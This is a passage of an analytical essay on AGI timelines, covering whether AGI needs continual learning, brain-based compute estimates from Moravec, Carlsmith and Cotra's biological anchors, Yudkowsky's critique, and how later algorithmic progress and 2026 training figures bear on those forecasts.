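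But the models might fall short for other reasons, such as careless reasoning or settling for the first idea that seems to work. Even a person with an excellent memory can have either fault.

A better experiment would measure improvement. The firm could give new employees and models the same series of tasks, correct them all the same way, and let the models keep notes. If both started badly and only the people improved, lasting learning would probably explain the gap. If the models were as far behind on the first day as in the third month, their judgement would be the more likely cause. Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, complains that people at AI conferences talk a lot about how smart agents are and very little about how much they learn, and has been designing benchmarks to measure that learning.

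### What counts as AGI, and what counts as the machine

If the definition of AGI includes the ability to learn, then AGI must learn in some way, but it is an open question whether it must do so on the job and by updating its weights. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that an AI that answers hard questions with checkable answers doesn't need to. An AI that replaces an average office worker could probably manage with good notes in some jobs but not in others. Byrnes's example of a machine that founds a company and runs it alone for years is much more demanding, because the company would face customers, products and rivals that didn't exist when the machine's training ended.

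Byrnes has an even stricter test, which is whether a group sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of a century would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks a group of human geniuses would, but he doesn't believe today's LLMs could, however long their context windows were. This is the strongest argument that AGI must keep learning as people do, because a century of new ideas wouldn't fit in anyone's notes, and a newcomer who hadn't grown up with those ideas couldn't follow them.

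The answer depends a lot on what counts as a single system. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts a group of AGIs working together as an AGI too. By that logic, a sealed data centre in which LLMs also train their own successors might count as one system that learns continually, even though no model inside it changes its own weights. Byrnes doubts that such a loop would produce useful new concepts.

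The reader who debated linear algebra with Byrnes thought that AI might not need anything so ambitious to automate AI research, because the field has well-developed concepts that models have already learned, and many improvements require little that is new. If the reader is right, AI that can't learn on the job could help invent AI that can. Continual learning might then be necessary for AGI in Byrnes's demanding sense, but the need for it might delay AGI very little.

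## Forecasts that use the brain as a yardstick

When AGI arrives also depends on how much computing power it needs, which forecasters have estimated from the brain for almost forty years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does, scaled it up to the whole brain and got 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and make human-level AI possible by then. Supercomputers reached it in time, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) uses this forecast as the first of several cautionary examples. Another is Ray Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain, which was 2,000 times higher than Moravec's.

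### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 estimate. He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If each signal is equivalent to 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

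The range is wide because the uncertainties multiply. The synapse count and the firing rate could each be off by a factor of ten, and the operations per signal by a factor of a hundred, for a combined factor of 10,000. Better recordings could narrow the firing rate. The operations per signal are much harder to estimate, because they depend on which details of a synapse's chemistry matter to what a person can do. The total also has to cover learning. Carlsmith thinks it probably does, partly because learning works on slower timescales than signalling, but not all of his experts agreed.

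He also made an estimate from a machine that does part of the brain's job. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with a person takes about 10¹⁰ operations per second. He assumed that this work occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, and that matching everything those neurons do would take 100 times as much computing. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is inside the range, but Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", and similar estimates from networks that imitate the retina gave him weak evidence that the range is too low.

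His other methods were a ceiling from the Landauer limit and an estimate based on how much information the brain moves, which he didn't examine in detail. Taking the methods together, he concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. Both figures assume the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. When he wrote, a $10,000 chip could already do 10¹⁴ operations per second.

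### A lifetime of computing

Carlsmith's figure is for running a mind that has already learned. The human-lifetime anchor adds the cost of the learning. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so by that age a brain has done

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

On Carlsmith's full range, the brain performs between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations in a lifetime. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, so on the central estimate the next generation of models would reach the lifetime total.

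Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy considered several estimates of how much computing a machine might need for training. The lowest was the amount a human brain does in a lifetime, and the highest was the amount evolution used to produce the brain. Between these extremes, Cotra imagined training a brain-sized network with the methods of the day, which need far more examples than a person does. Yudkowsky quotes figures of 10¹⁶ operations per second for such a network and 10¹³ training examples. The total then depends on how long each example lasts. A prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, while a decision about running a company may take a year to evaluate.

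| What AGI might need | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ |
| A brain-sized network, one-second examples | 10²⁹ |
| A brain-sized network, one-day examples | about 10³⁴ |
| A brain-sized network, one-year examples | about 3 × 10³⁶ |
| A rerun of evolution | more than 10⁴⁰ |

Another anchor based the number of parameters on the size of the genome. Cotra gave each possibility a weight and projected how quickly chips and algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

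### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that no choice of anchor would help. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argued that they also use operations differently, and that people take comparisons of operations seriously only because they don't know how either one turns operations into intelligence.

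In Yudkowsky's view, the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware AGI requires given what they know. Only the first can be forecast by extending a graph. A researcher in 1960 with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution to get AGI. By 2021 researchers knew how to train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error and needs far less computing than rerunning evolution. Yudkowsky expected further discoveries to reduce the computing required to less than a brain uses.

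Current training practice fits his point about different uses. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A network with 150 trillion parameters, one for each synapse, would use up 10²⁴ operations after about 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly one token for every second of the lifetime. Developers would instead follow the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and use the same budget to train a network more than a thousand times smaller on more than a thousand times as much text.

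The analogy with watts is overstated, though, because two machines can do the same multiplications while using very different amounts of energy. If brains and AI compute similar things, a count of operations should carry over from one to the other better than wattage does. Brains and AI may compute similar things in vision, but nobody knows whether they do in planning or mathematics.

### Replies from Cotra's side

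One defence of the report was that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions it doesn't make about how people will develop transformative AI. An estimate of what one route would require can be useful even if developers take another.

Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue, and he wrote some of the best replies to his own argument for an imaginary Open Philanthropy. One reply is that the estimate is a soft upper limit. If training a brain-sized network by known methods would work, AGI can't need much more compute than that, and any discovery would reduce the amount. Yudkowsky answered that it probably wouldn't work. He expected the GPT design to stall not very far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. His imaginary opponent then pointed out that if the method might fail, Yudkowsky couldn't also say that Cotra's date was bound to be too late. He admitted "some justice to that" and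 claimed only that people could learn very little from the method and that, separately, he expected AGI sooner.

Another reply was that Cotra had already allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing needed for a given task would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that a new idea can't be treated as a reduction in the computing an old one needs. He said Cotra's assumption implied that someone using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power could have produced professional-level Go play, which he clearly didn't believe.

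His prediction of a stall has held up poorly. Models far better than GPT-4 are still mostly transformers trained by gradient descent, although developers have added much more reinforcement learning. He also doubted mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are now common. But he had mentioned them as an example of a modest change that could make Cotra's figures inaccurate if it cut costs faster than she assumed, and costs did fall faster.

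### Why the date was too late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast using a comparison by John Crox. Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how cheap chips would become, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, whereas the research group Epoch AI estimates that they became three times as efficient each year.

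Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate for AGI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow benchmarks than on something so broad. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Effective compute, meaning operations multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and the mistake compounds each year. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

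The error in the forecast date therefore didn't come from using the brain as a yardstick. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network that plans over hours to days, barely changes the answer. He can't tell whether this was good method or luck. He also thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm that hasn't appeared, but he had said that AGI would come before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone replaced it, and the first seems to be happening.

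### A million dollars, or one gaming card

Cannell and Byrnes expect that once people know how to build AGI, it will be much cheaper than most of Cotra's anchors suggest. Cannell claimed in 2022 that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in about a month, for $1 million.

This is the lifetime anchor in another form. Cannell estimates that 1,000 GPUs can run about 1,000 copies of such a model at human speed, so the copies together gain 83 years of experience in a month. A good GPU of that time could do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 1,000 of them could do about 8 × 10²³ in a month. The price is also realistic. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000, and at that rate a lifetime costs less than $700,000.

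Real models have cost more than Cannell's price. Willison (2025) quotes a note saying that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. This doesn't refute Cannell, because his price applies only to someone who already knows the secrets, but nobody can test his claim until somebody finds them.

In 2025, Byrnes went much further, guessing that an AGI thinking at human speed would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, and that the same card could also train it from scratch. Such a card does very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. At the central estimate, the brain does 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime, which would take the card more than 300 years. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it does only 10²², which would take about three years. Byrnes's guess therefore requires either that the brain does much less computing than the central estimate,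 or that the AGI's algorithm wastes much less computing than the brain does.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. If the brain's synapses correspond to 100 trillion parameters of one byte each, storing them takes 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the 32 gigabytes on a top gaming card.

A defender of Byrnes could reply that an AGI doesn't need a parameter for every synapse, since it only has to store what a person knows. Conscious thought seems to run at about 10 bits per second. Storing every bit from 30 years of 16-hour days would take about 0.8 gigabytes, which easily fits on the card. But this estimate leaves out most of what people learn unconsciously, such as how to recognise a voice or catch a ball, and nobody has measured how much space that takes. Language models small enough for a gaming card are also much less capable than large ones. Byrnes expects a different algorithm to overcome this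 limitation, so his figure depends on the same undiscovered algorithm as the rest of his case.

### A hundred lifetimes

AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, so for years outsiders had to guess how the biggest models compared with the anchors. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov commented there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

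On the central estimate, 10²⁶ operations is 100 lifetimes. It is 10,000 lifetimes at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and one at the top.

People disagree about whether AGI already exists, so they interpret the figure differently. If the best Claude models qualify, AGI took no more than about 100 lifetimes of computing, and the simplest anchor was the best one. Others agree with Byrnes that these models are still missing something basic, and in their view a lifetime of computing was plainly not enough by itself. Google's PaLM passed 10²⁴ operations in 2022, and nobody seriously called it an AGI. Either the missing part is an idea, as Yudkowsky and Byrnes would say, or the brain does closer to 10¹⁷ operations per second and developers have only just matched a lifetime of that.

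Better algorithms complicate the comparison with Cotra's larger anchors, which assumed the methods of 2020. If efficiency tripled every year, a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to one trained with about 7 × 10²⁸ at 2020 efficiency, just short of the brain-sized network with one-second examples. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which would raise the figure to 5 × 10³⁰. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match earlier models might fall sixtyfold a year. Over six years, that rate would turn 10²⁶ into almost 5 × 10³⁶, past even the network with one-year examples, though it probably doesn't apply to reaching new levels of ability. These estimates differ by almost eight orders of magnitude after six years, while Carlsmith's range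 for the brain spans four, so forecasters now have more to gain from measuring algorithmic progress than from counting synapses.

Training operations have also become a poorer guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) notes that OpenAI broke with its earlier trend, under which GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan compared models by a combined benchmark score and by their loss after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports some of the results. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, with a loss of 0.876, but scored lower than o1, at 137. Most of o1's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason at length before answering.

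That extra reasoning uses computing power after training, which the lifetime anchor doesn't count. Suppose the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof used a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Generating its 130 billion tokens would then have taken about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a quarter of the lifetime anchor's estimate for a human lifetime. Processing the messages it received would have added more.

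### What would count for or against each forecast

Carlsmith's estimate is the easiest to support and the hardest to refute. A machine that everyone accepted as an AGI and that ran on 10¹⁵ operations per second would show that this much computation is enough. If no such machine appears, the estimate could still be right, because nobody may have written the right software yet. The best evidence against it would be AGIs that still needed 10¹⁸ operations per second after engineers had spent ten years trying to reduce that number.

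The lifetime anchor needs a deadline to be testable, because more efficient algorithms will eventually bring almost any training run down to a lifetime's 10²⁴ operations. If the first AGI took 10²⁶ operations and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training one would take 10²⁴ about four years later, so reaching that level by then would be little evidence for the anchor. If the first AGI took 10²⁹ operations, even with the algorithms of its day, that would be strong evidence against the lifetime anchor and would fit Cotra's larger anchors much better. Those larger anchors would look too high if people came to agree that the models of 2026 were already AGIs.

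If a new method suddenly cut the computing needed for AGI a thousandfold, that would support Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computing power doesn't indicate how much AGI will need, because no brain-based forecast could have predicted when the method would arrive. The claim would lose support if AGIs built in quite different ways all needed about as much computing as a brain. AGI arriving by ordinary gradient descent before 2030 would be less informative, because he allowed for that in 2021.

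Cannell and Byrnes both predict that AGI will become cheap once someone understands it. If Cannell is right, some group should be able to train one from scratch for about $1 million soon after the key ideas become public. A much harder test of Byrnes's guess would be whether a graduate student with a gaming card, and no help from a larger model, could train a program that learns a new trade as quickly as a person. If the first AGIs need thousands of GPUs, and later ones still need hundreds after years of work to shrink them, Byrnes will have been wrong about the hardware, though AGI might still run on an algorithm like the brain's.
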